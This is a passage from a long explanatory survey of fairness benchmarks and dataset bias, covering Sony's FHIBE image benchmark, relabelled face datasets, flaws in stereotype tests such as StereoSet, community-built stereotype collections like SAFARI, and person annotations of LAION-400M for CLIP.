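AEquity's main tests used 512 people from each group. A random sample may not include that many people from a small group until the team has spent much of its budget, so the team has to recruit by group from the start.

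Repeated checks produce more false alarms because they increase the number of tests. A team that tests seven attributes every month for a year runs 84 tests. It could limit false alarms by setting the dates of the checks in advance and using a stricter threshold for each one.

Recruiting more patients can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose AEquity's scores indicate that the dataset needs more Black patients, and the team finds them at a hospital that treats the most serious cases. Race and hospital would then both predict the disease, and G-AUDIT's utility scores for both would rise. In experiments by Compton and colleagues, adding X-rays from a second hospital system did damage in much the same way. The team therefore has to recalculate the scores after each change in recruitment.

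In return, the team has remedies that an auditor of ISIC 2019 does not. It can send the same camera to both clinics, ask the cancer clinic for more benign lesions, or tell photographers to put a ruler in every picture or in none. It can also start recording an attribute it forgot, and ask earlier patients about it while it still has their contact details. An auditor of the finished collection can mostly only drop images, reweight them or warn users. None of these studies compares a team that ran the checks during collection with one that waited until the end, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

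## Building an image benchmark for fairness from the start

In November 2025, Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a carefully collected set of photographs of real people for testing whether vision systems work equally well for different groups. Sony AI described the benchmark in *Nature*. Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press summary, gives its size as 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions. The team followed the 2023 recommendations on purpose statements and self-reported attributes, which several of its members had helped write.

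The team expected building the benchmark to be fairly easy, but it took three years. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says that following ethicists' recommendations turned out to be very different from making them.

### Recruitment, pay and consent

As Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Sony considered ten data vendors, gave six a small trial and hired four. The vendors recruited people to submit new photographs of themselves or ones they had taken since 2011. Sony required the vendors to pay everyone at least their local minimum wage. Before signing a consent form, recruits learned that their pictures would be public and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes.

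The rules for taking part had practical or legal reasons, but they also narrowed the dataset.

| Rule | What FHIBE mostly lacks as a result |
|---|---|
| Adults only | Children |
| No residents of mainland China or of countries under American sanctions | Everyday scenes from those places |
| No residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington | More than a quarter of Americans |
| At least two of three questions right on an English test | People who speak no English |
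| A camera or phone from 2011 or later, with at least 8 megapixels | Poor-quality images, such as those from old security cameras |

The four states all have laws on biometric or personal data, which probably explains their exclusion. Xiang told AIhub that including pictures of children would have made the benchmark more useful and diverse, but that children's privacy and rights made this too complicated.

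People can withdraw from FHIBE at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to handle each request within 30 days, release a new version without the person's images, and email everyone who downloaded the old version asking them to delete it. ImageNet's creators had no such way to reach people with copies. Sony depends on those users to comply, and it can't undo publications or models already based on the images. Withdrawals also change the benchmark, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

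### What the team recorded

| Who or what supplied the information | Examples |
|---|---|
| The person in the picture | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hairstyle, pose, activity |
| The main person in the picture | Weather, lighting, scene, camera position |
| The camera's own file | Camera model, shutter speed, aperture, focal length |
| Annotators | Head pose, distance from the camera, outlines of body parts |

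People reported both their natural skin tone and how it looked in the photograph. Dim light can make anyone's skin look darker, so a tester can use the two reports to distinguish a model that does badly on dark skin from one that does badly in dim light.

The team asked for pronouns because people commonly disclose them, and Xiang says the team did not collect sex or gender identity. The datasheet's detailed table of attributes lists pronouns but not sex or gender identity, but its later list of what people reported includes gender identity and biological sex.

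Questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and Sony publishes the answers only as totals. This protects the participants, but it means nobody outside Sony can use FHIBE to compare a model's error rates for those with and without disabilities.

The vendors' own checks did not meet Sony's standard. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that the team built its own image verification system and eventually hired specialists to inspect every batch. Software checked most of the camera requirements, and a reverse image search looked for pictures copied from the web, though Hutiri and Hoag admit that such searches miss some. The team had to trust the reported ages and pronouns.

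### A skew that the team noticed during collection

In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), researcher Julienne LaChance says the vendors were meeting their targets for each attribute separately, and their pictures showed people with varied skin tones. But the only people swimming or doing yoga were white, while others just stood in front of generic backdrops.

Counting skin tones would not have revealed this bias, because it is an association between skin tone and activity, not a shortage of any group. The bias would also have made test results misleading. Suppose a model that locates people's limbs does badly on swimmers. If every swimmer in the dataset is white, the model's error rate for white people rises, and a tester might attribute the errors to skin tone when the water caused them.

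The team responded by defining 1,234 groups that combined demographic attributes with the context of the picture. An auditor could have found the same skew in the finished dataset but could not have requested new photos of people swimming to correct it. Sony AI does not report how much the skew shrank, so the example shows that a team can act on bias while building a dataset, but not how much this helps.

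### What FHIBE found in models

The team tested models built for single tasks, such as RetinaFace, which finds faces, and ArcFace, which judges whether two pictures show the same person. *FHIBE*, the team's post on Springer Nature's community site, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin. The results varied by model and task, so a developer can't assume that one model's weaknesses apply to another.

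The team also tested two *vision-language models*, which handle images and text together. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, and BLIP-2 answers questions about images. CLIP misgendered people based on their hairstyle and presentation. BLIP-2 disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings and gave toxic responses linking them with crime.

The finding about CLIP needed both self-reported pronouns and a record of hairstyle. With invented numbers, a test might look like this:

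| Pronouns | Hair | People | Misgendered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | Long | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| She/her | Short | 200 | 76 | 38% |
| He/him | Short | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| He/him | Long | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The model misgenders 10% of women and 5% of men. Recording hair length shows that most of these errors involve short-haired women and long-haired men, who are 15% of the people but 72% of those misgendered. Without the hair column, the obvious remedy would be to add more pictures of women, but adding 10,000 pictures of long-haired women would probably make the problem worse.

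The pronouns matter just as much. If annotators had guessed each person's gender, some would have relied on hair too. Whenever an annotator and the model both mistook a short-haired woman for a man, the test would have counted the model as correct.

The finding about rural settings also depended on a record of the scene. If more of the people with African ancestry had been photographed in fields, a model that mentioned fields would only have been describing the pictures. A tester who knows the scene can compare people photographed in similar places.

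The team added the vision-language tests near the end of the project, outside its original plan. With so many recorded attributes, some differences will appear by chance. Both models are also several years old. The tests show that FHIBE can expose such faults, but not how common they are in the models people use now.

### Benchmarks made by labelling old images

Most teams can't spend three years on a benchmark, and a quicker method is to add labels to an existing collection of pictures. Three benchmarks made this way all had to be labeled without asking the people in the pictures anything.

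*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), released by Meta, uses 32,000 images showing 50,000 people from SA-1B, a large collection that Meta had assembled for a different task. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labels part of WIDER-FACE, a standard test for programs that find faces. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) uses 1,505 faces from UTKFace and keeps that collection's labels.

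| | People or images | Source of group labels | What the makers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 1,981 people | The people themselves | Children, residents of some places |
| FACET | 50,000 people | Trained annotators | Race, images with more than five relevant people |
| WIDER-FAIR | 16,256 images | One annotator | Any image with an uncertain face |
| FairLens | 1,505 images | An earlier dataset | Anyone under 25 or over 65 |

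FACET labels people's appearance carefully and acknowledges that the labels are guesses. It records "perceived gender presentation" instead of gender, and leaves out race on the grounds that it is not visible. For skin tone, three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring shades on a ten-shade scale, and the dataset keeps all their choices. An annotator also labelled the lighting on each person.

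The choice of pictures was harder to control. The team wanted people in recognisable roles, such as nurse or guitarist, and began with 1,239 categories of person. It kept only those with at least 500 pictures in the full version of ImageNet, so that the test would work with existing models, and further trimming left 52. It then searched captions and tags for related words. Roles with too few pictures in ImageNet therefore could not appear in FACET, whatever the annotators did later.

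### How exclusions changed WIDER-FAIR

Moussi and colleagues asked their annotator to mark each face as Asian, Black, Indian or White, and as male or female. The researchers removed the whole image if the annotator was unsure about any face, or if a person in it belonged to another group, such as Native Americans. They also removed every image with a very small, blurred or hidden face.

There were sensible reasons for the exclusions. A forced guess would have put errors into the labels, and blur might have affected one group more than others. But dropping every picture with an uncertain face removes a much larger share of crowds than of portraits. If the annotator is unsure about 5% of faces at random, a picture of one person has a 95% chance of being kept, and a picture of ten people has a chance of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The rule also removes everyone whose ancestry is hard to guess,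 along with anyone else in their pictures. The remaining test is easier than WIDER-FACE, and it can't show how well a detector works on the people it leaves out.

About 71% of what remains is White. (The paper describes 16,256 images, but the counts for separate groups of people add up to the same number, so one of the two is probably a count of faces.) To check the labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict them from face measurements, and it mostly succeeded. That suggests the annotator was consistent, though the labels could still be wrong, because a consistent mistake would also have passed this check.

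The benchmark still produced useful results. Moussi and colleagues trained a face detector several times, leaving out one group each time, and measured the share of faces each version found.

| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
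| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

The detector found fewer Black faces in every version. Leaving Black people out of the training data made this two or three points worse, while leaving out Asian or Indian people did not noticeably worsen detection for those groups.

A second experiment shows how looking only at the gap between groups can mislead developers. When the researchers left women out of training, the gap between the sexes narrowed from 3.0 points to 1.4, but the detector had become worse at finding women, whom it had previously found more easily than men.

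Someone labelling existing images also has to give up some information, as the choice between ethnicity and skin tone shows. Moussi and colleagues rejected skin tone because lighting changes it too much, citing two pictures of Barack Obama in which his skin looks quite different. FHIBE's makers could record natural tone, apparent tone and lighting together because they could ask the people photographed.

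### Questions that do not need better labels

Existing images are good enough for some tests. Khazaie and colleagues showed each face to eight vision-language models with 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions were unanswerable, such as whether the person is more likely to be a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The correct reply to these was "Cannot tell", whoever was in the picture, so a wrong label for race or sex did not affect the score.

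On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, Ovis2.5, gave the right reply 93.8% of the time and the worst, Llama-3.2-Vision, 21.9%. When asked to assign a role or status that a face can't reveal, Llama-3.2-Vision did so 99% of the time. This rate differed by only 0.7 points across groups, so the model would have looked very fair on a test of equal treatment.

FairLens is weaker in its labels and its sample, which comparisons between groups depend on. UTKFace allows only two genders and puts 83 of the 1,505 people under "Other". The 110 "seniors" are all aged 60 to 65 because the makers had removed anyone older.

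In the most striking comparison, a model called InternVL3 gave Black people unfavourable answers to healthcare questions nine times as often as it did Asian people (0.9% against 0.1%). But with 171 Asian faces and six such questions, 0.1% is about one answer. One more unfavourable answer would have cut the ratio to between four and five. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals.

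### The comparison with 27 datasets

Sony's researchers compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets of people. According to Nature Asia, they found that FHIBE set a higher standard for diversity and consent, and had more self-reported information about its participants. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reported that no existing dataset fully met Sony's standards.

These are reasonable criteria, but the team helped write them and designed FHIBE to satisfy them, so the result is not surprising. Gustafson and colleagues did something similar in 2023. They compared FACET with eight datasets on size, attributes covered and tasks supported, and FACET did very well. Consent was not one of their criteria. On size, FACET would still rank well above FHIBE, since it includes about 25 times as many people.

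FACET is the better choice for a buyer who wants to know whether a detector misses dark-skinned people in some occupations. FHIBE is better for questions that depend on how people describe themselves, or on distinguishing a person's skin tone from the effect of lighting, because it contains information that relabelling could not add to FACET.

### Cost and sample size

The photographs cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the software platform cost another $450,000. The total, which excludes the salaries of the 25 Sony staff who worked on the project, comes to roughly $74 per image, compared with $1.08 for the crowdsourced pictures of objects in GeoDE. Later projects could spend less on the fixed costs if they copied Sony's procedures, as Xiang hopes they will.

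FHIBE is still small for some of its purposes. The plan called for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would mean about 40 people and 200 images per group. Several images of one person are also worth less than the same number of images of different people, because a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. If each person contributes $m$ images, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 to 1, then $n$ images are worth about

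$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five images per person and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, 200 images provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, far short of the 680 per group needed to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. FHIBE is large enough for broad comparisons, such as between the two main sets of pronouns, but it can reveal only very wide gaps between the 50 smaller groups. At the same price per person, the photographs alone would cost about $5.3 million if 680 people were recruited for each of these groups.

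Hutiri and Hoag also report that the groups were unequal, with too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. One of the main findings is that performance is worse on older people. The shortage of older people makes the size of that gap less certain but does not by itself create one.

In an interview with AI Magazine (2026), Xiang also concedes that collections made with consent often have less visual variety than pictures taken from the web. A model could do well on FHIBE and still fail in conditions the dataset's participants never photographed.

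### Limits on use, and whether anyone has changed a model

Sony owns FHIBE, paid for it and employs the people who evaluated it. The company also makes cameras and image sensors, and benefits from a reputation for responsible AI. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the images for free and repeat the tests, which is a better safeguard than Sony's assurances. An outside ethics board also approved the project before data collection began.

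The terms nevertheless rule out some important tests. Nobody may use FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or *biometric categorisation* (sorting people into groups by their physical features). On a plain reading, that would prevent an auditor from repeating the Gender Shades test with FHIBE, since the programs in that audit sorted faces by gender. The restrictions keep participants' images from being used to improve systems they might object to, but they also prevent auditors from using FHIBE to check those systems for bias.

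Xiang told AIhub that several teams at Sony had used FHIBE to check their models, and that many outside institutions had downloaded it. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* also reports that Sony uses it in ethics reviews. None of these accounts names a model that a developer changed because of FHIBE results, or gives error rates from before and after a change. Sony records who downloads the dataset and why, but not what they do with it. There is much better evidence that developers changed their models in response to Gender Shades, which used photographs of politicians who had not agreed to take part.

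## Building bias checks into language benchmarks

FHIBE, Sony's image benchmark, is a separate test, so developers who aren't already looking for bias have little reason to run it. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed building bias checks into the general benchmarks developers already use. They argued that a general language benchmark should test the skill it is meant to test, have correct labels, and contain enough items to tell good models apart. They said it should also reveal harmful social biases and favour an unbiased model over an otherwise equal biased one.

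Ordinary benchmarks can reward biased models, because their items come from existing text or from crowdworkers and reflect common stereotypes. Suppose a test asks whom "she" refers to in 100 sentences about a nurse and an engineer, and the nurse is the right answer in 90 of them. A model that always picks the nurse scores 90%, so developers choose it over a model that follows the grammar and is right 85% of the time. Bowman and Dahl point out that researchers share trained models widely, so a model built for research can soon end up in a product.

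They admit that no list of biases suits every country. Caste, for example, affects hiring in India and sometimes in the United States, where a researcher could easily overlook it. They also do not know how to make a general dataset free of bias. They therefore suggest that developers run companion tests, each for one kind of bias, whenever they run the main benchmark.

SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tasks, included a bias check. To see their results on any task, users also had to run Winogender, which checks whether gender affects how a model links pronouns to occupations. But most papers that reported SuperGLUE results left out the Winogender score. Bowman and Dahl consider stricter remedies, such as conference rules or a combined score that developers can't separate into parts. They conclude that there is still no clear institutional model for ensuring that people build and use bias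 measures when they are most needed.

Researchers have built many more measures since then. HELM, a large general benchmark from 2022, scores models on bias, fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy. One of its bias measures counts words associated with demographic groups, such as Hispanic surnames, in a model's output and compares the counts with an equal split. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) found little justification for the choice of groups or for the equal split. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) counted 124 bias benchmarks in studies of multilingual and non-English models up to the end of 2024. Developers may not run a published benchmark, though, and a badly designed one can mislead those who do.

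### A stereotype test that measures the wrong thing

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used collections of sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is supposed to express a stereotype and the other to contradict or weaken it. The score is the share of pairs in which a language model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and an unbiased model should score 50%.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined samples from these two collections and from Winogender and WinoBias, which both test how models link pronouns to occupations. The title refers to a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, that opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon.

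A less obvious fault appears in the pair "The mother was caring" and "The mother was mean". StereoSet counts a model's preference for the first sentence as stereotyping. But the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which devalues work in the home and casts men as uninterested parents. The pair can't test for that belief because it doesn't mention fathers. A better pair would keep the adjective and change the parent, as in "The mother was caring" and "The father was caring".

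Two invented models show the difference. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the last word.

| | "The mother was caring" | "The mother was mean" | "The father was caring" | Original pair | Repaired pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 1% | 4% | Stereotyped | No difference |
| Model 2 | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | No preference | Four times as likely for mothers |

The original pair gets both models wrong. It marks down the model that treats parents alike and passes the one that doesn't.

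Blodgett and colleagues group pairs with this fault among those that express no meaningful stereotype. An editor checked about 100 tests from each collection and found the following shares, which are probably underestimates. The last column comes from the researchers' own check for all the faults on their list.

| Collection | No meaningful stereotype | Free of every listed fault |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 17% | 6% |
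| StereoSet, sentence with a follow-up | 11% | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12% | 3% |
| WinoBias | 1% | 22% or 38%, depending on the part |
| Winogender | 4% | 58% |

Some faults are minor, such as typing errors, but even ignoring these, at most 10% of the pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are sound. The judgements are partly subjective, and a more lenient reader would accept more pairs, but the difference between collections is still large. Crowdworkers supplied the material for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Researchers wrote WinoBias and Winogender themselves, with tighter control, but these cover only gender and occupation.

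Swapping the group named in a stereotype does not always produce a usable pair. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, collected stereotypes from 37 regions and translated them into 16 languages. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) used 304 of these stereotypes to build pairs that differ only in the group. In "Working women can't be good mothers", however, changing "women" to "men" means changing "mothers" too. Dropping such cases, and those with an unsuitable word order, left 194 usable stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese. A benchmark built only from pairs that differ in the group alone therefore leaves out many real stereotypes.

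### Taking the repaired pair through the design steps

Liu and colleagues adapted a school-testing procedure that could catch such faults early. An exam board can't observe reading comprehension directly, so it must show that answers to its questions are evidence of it. Benchmark designers have the same problem when they measure stereotyping. In the adapted procedure, called *evidence-centred benchmark design*, they first state who will use the results and for what. They then work through five modules, and for each one they describe their choice, justify it and gather evidence that it works. A worksheet breaks this down into 20 questions.

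For the mother and father pair, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Choice | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Help a developer choose between two versions of a writing assistant | Developers say which decisions the score would change |
| Capability: what to measure | A tendency to link caring with mothers more than with fathers | Research on the harm done by this belief |
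| Content: which items | The repaired pair, in several wordings | Mothers and fathers agree that it expresses the stereotype |
| Adaptation: how to present the items | Plain text, without instructions or examples | Results stay similar when the items appear in a chat |
| Assembly: how many items, and which | Equal numbers for each stereotype about parents | A sample-size calculation |
| Evidence from one item | How much likelier "caring" is after "The mother was" than after "The father was" | The model's own stories about parents show the same difference |
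| Evidence from all items together | The share of pairs that lean towards the stereotype, and the average size of the lean | The score separates models that people have independently judged more and less biased |

The single-item measure uses the probability of the adjective given the parent, because comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would count it as bias if the model simply assigned a higher probability to the word "mother" than to "father".

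Aggregate scores can also be misleading. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly prefers the opposite in the other half scores 50%, the ideal result. Blodgett and colleagues also object that a simple count gives a trivial stereotype the same weight as a dangerous one.

Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on HELM, SuperGLUE and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The benchmarks' makers had described many of their choices but justified fewer and rarely tested them. HELM, for instance, reused BoolQ to measure social bias, although its questions were not designed for that purpose. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they could have missed evidence published elsewhere. They also leave open whether people who use the worksheet build better benchmarks.

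An easy way to test a benchmark's items is to reword them. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, reworded 362 English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, and gave both versions to ten open models. The models typically chose the same continuation for both versions only 70% of the time. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly, but an item whose result depends on its exact wording is poor evidence about a stereotype. A benchmark's makers could drop such items before release.

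Kumar also calculated how many items such a test needs. A test with about 360 items detected a shift of 0.04 in a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, 70% of the time, but detected a shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would require about 850 items.

### Whose judgement becomes the label

Many benchmarks use people's judgements of whether a sentence is hateful or an action acceptable as the correct labels. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether those labels fit some people's views better than others'. Volunteers judged 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgements about everyday behaviour, and 300 from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech, on a website where they could compare their answers with those of other people and of AI systems. The 1,096 participants, from 87 countries, gave 16,299 answers and reported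 their demographic details.

The researchers averaged each group's answers to each item, then calculated the correlation between those averages and the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's averages rise and fall exactly in line with the labels.

| Group | Social Chemistry | Dynahate | Answers per Social Chemistry item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 | 0.70 | 28 |
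| Lived longest in Latin America | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 24 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.46 | 7 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets fit the views of Western, white, young and college-educated people best, but the last column is a reason to treat this conclusion with caution. An average of ten people's answers is steadier than one person's, so it generally correlates better with other measures. Given the level of agreement within each group, a standard correction predicts that Black participants' correlation on Social Chemistry would be about 15% lower than white participants' even if both groups held the same views, which is close to the observed difference of 16%.

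The result for language is more convincing. Non-native English speakers gave about seven answers per item. With that many answers, the expected correlation on Social Chemistry was about 0.70 if they held the same views as native speakers, but the actual correlation was 0.62. Some may have misread the English, though that would also be a reason not to use one group's labels for everyone.

The Social Chemistry labels also matched the people who had made them, who were largely white, college-educated American women. In the new study, women on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad, while men rated it as okay. If a team labels such items by majority vote, the result depends on the makeup of its annotator pool. Santy and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from different backgrounds and publishing their answers separately, so that users can see where groups disagree.

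### Stereotypes that English tests leave out

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which covers evaluation in general, reports that 56% of multilingual test material is translated from English and 36% was written by people in the language itself. The remaining 8% is partly adapted.

Translation can make a test item unusable. Finnish has one word for both "he" and "she", so two sentences that differ only in that pronoun become identical. An item about a star quarterback may survive translation but mean little to people who don't follow American football. A larger problem is that the English test leaves out biases that matter in other cultures. Gamboa and colleagues found researchers adding caste for India, household registration for China, and family structure for Korea. However, for about half of the benchmarks in their survey, developers had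 involved local annotators or experts without recording what cultural problems they dealt with, so users can't tell how well the items fit the local culture.

In *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with two organisations in Africa and began by interviewing 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone, in the participants' own languages. Interviewers asked each person to list 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country and rate how offensive and how widespread each one was. They chose the telephone because many people have limited internet access and ordinary keyboards lack some of the letters these languages need.

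SAFARI contains 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 across 15 African languages. Many concern groups that an American crowdworker would be unlikely to name, such as the Ewe of Ghana and the Kamba of Kenya, who are both stereotypically linked to witchcraft. StereoSet covers seven African nationalities, but people in the United States supplied the stereotypes. Even an earlier multilingual collection that included Kenyan Swahili shares only four group names with SAFARI's Swahili part, which adds 168 new ones.

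SAFARI still relied partly on translation. For every language except Swahili, interviewers wrote the answers down in English, and linguists later translated them back. Interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English, so the written versions may be milder than what people said.

Other teams have worked through schools and community groups in Latin America. Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) built *HESEIA*, a dataset of 46,499 sentences, through a course for 370 high-school teachers that also involved 5,370 students. The teachers wrote pairs of sentences about stereotypes in their subjects and communities. Ivetta and colleagues report that language models missed more of these stereotypes than of those in earlier datasets. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* reports that methods for removing bias worked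 less well on its community-sourced stereotypes than on popular benchmarks. That suggests developers had tuned those methods to familiar examples.

These results are also a reason not to rely on a model to write the items. In *Scalable and Culturally Specific Stereotype Dataset Construction via Human-LLM Collaboration*, Ma, Guerrerio and Vosoughi cut costs by having language models help generate stereotypes from several Spanish-speaking countries, including some that English-centred resources lacked. But a model is unlikely to propose a stereotype it can't recognise, so people still have to supply those.

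One test per language is not enough either. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) adapted BBQ, an American question-answering test for bias, to Spain and added new items based on a public survey there. *SESGO* (2025) used a different set of 4,156 Spanish prompts for Latin America, because prejudice there reflects the region's own colonial history and inequality.

### Why a lower score in translation can mislead

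Kumar's study also tested what happens when auditors translate English items and compare the scores. It covered seven other languages and measured each item as

$$\text{stereotype score} = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the model's average probabilities per word fragment for the stereotyped continuation and the opposite one. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The ten models averaged 0.536 in English, 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili, and every model scored lower in every other language than in English. An auditor could easily conclude that the models were less biased in Hindi.

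The items with the highest scores in English mostly did not have the highest scores in Hindi, as they should have if the same biases had merely weakened. The correlation between an item's English score and its translated score was 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English. Yet rewording an item within Hindi barely changed its score (a correlation of 0.84), so the models had stable preferences in Hindi that differed from their English ones. Individual scores were also as far from 0.5 as before. Scores on opposite sides of 0.5 can cancel out in an average. For example, two items that score 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.5, although the model has a clear preference on both.

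A lower average score doesn't show that a model is fairer. The study can't establish whether the Hindi preferences match prejudices that Hindi speakers hold. The fall in scores came mainly from StereoSet items, so the faults that Blodgett and colleagues found in those items may have contributed.

### Newer models on the new tests

Verma and colleagues tested six commercial models on SAFARI's stereotypes by giving them pairs of sentences and asking whether the first implies the second. An invented example is "A liar bought a bus ticket" and "A politician bought a bus ticket". The first sentence doesn't mention politicians, so a model that infers the second is relying on a stereotype. The table shows how often the three newest models did so, in English and then in the local language.

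| Country and language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Swahili | 36.2%, 38.8% | 22.0%, 17.0% | 28.5%, 26.9% |
| Ghana, Akan | 21.4%, 34.4% | 9.3%, 19.5% | 14.1%, 29.5% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 18.7%, 30.7% | 7.8%, 16.8% | 15.8%, 30.2% |
| South Africa, Zulu | 16.0%, 18.6% | 4.5%, 4.2% | 12.1%, 17.8% |

An English-only test would have missed much of the problem in Ghana and Nigeria. The test also remained useful for these newer models, which relied on stereotypes more often than their companies' older models (Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 23 of 24 comparisons. Verma and colleagues suspect that models often fail to respond meaningfully in languages they handle badly. If so, some of the older models' lower rates in African languages reflect poor comprehension, and a model's stereotyping could become visible only as its command of the language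 improves. Poor comprehension wouldn't explain the newer models' higher rates in English. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Well-known bias tests are becoming outdated faster. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that recent models score too well on them for the results to distinguish one model from another. These tests mostly require a model to recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence. For *StereoTales*, the team instead collected over 650,000 freely written stories from 23 models in ten languages. Harmful stereotypes were common in the stories from every company's models, and they shifted with the prompt's language towards groups that face prejudice where that language is spoken. A model can therefore pass a test with direct questions about a stereotype and still include that stereotype in a story.

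Community-built collections of stereotypes can be reused in other formats if their makers recorded where each stereotype applies. *RedVox* (2026) selected 181 stereotypes from SHADES that were relevant to five European languages as a starting point for tests of speech models. Verma and colleagues also suggest using SAFARI's stereotypes to reduce bias in models. A developer who does that should hold some back for testing, because a model can learn to handle the stereotypes it was trained on without becoming fairer about others.

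## Image-text models: whether the training data explains the bias and when to change it

Benchmarks such as FHIBE and SAFARI measure bias in models after training. To prevent that bias, a developer needs to know how much of it comes from the training data, and whether changing the data late in training works as well as changing it from the start. Researchers have studied both questions in CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned images on the web.

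A CLIP model has two parts, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. At each step of training it receives a large batch of pairs, for example 16,384 images with their captions. It compares each image with every caption in the batch and turns the results into probabilities. If $z^v$ is the image's list of numbers and $z^t_k$ is the list for caption $k$, the probability that caption $k$ belongs to the image is

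$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\langle z^v, z^t_k\rangle / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle z^v, z^t_j\rangle / T)}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures how similar two lists are and $T$ sets how strongly the model favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the right caption and lowers the others. Nobody tells the model what a pilot is. If most photographs captioned "pilot" show men, a man's face helps to pick out the right caption, so the model learns to link the two. Afterwards, people can use the model as a classifier by offering it labels such as "man" and "woman" and taking the better match. Developers also build CLIP into larger systems, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

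### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, has no record of who appears in its pictures, so for years researchers could only guess how its composition affected the models trained on it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) supplied these labels for the 90.7% of images still online in September 2022. Detection software drew 276.8 million boxes around people, and the researchers discarded those less than 30 pixels wide or high, leaving 199.9 million.

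To label perceived gender, the researchers had three vision-language models judge a sample of three million boxes. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes where the models mostly agreed, and ran it on the rest. They labelled perceived race similarly, using seven categories. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the boxes.

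The captions also differed between groups. Among images whose captions included a crime-related word, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high.

The race labels show the limit of labelling people afterwards. Two people checked 648 images, and the researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and each person, and was 0.654 between the two people. A better classifier would therefore help very little, because there is no settled answer for it to learn. For example, annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. A team that balances web images before training has the same problem, because it has to guess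 the same attributes.

### What a fit of 60 to 70% means

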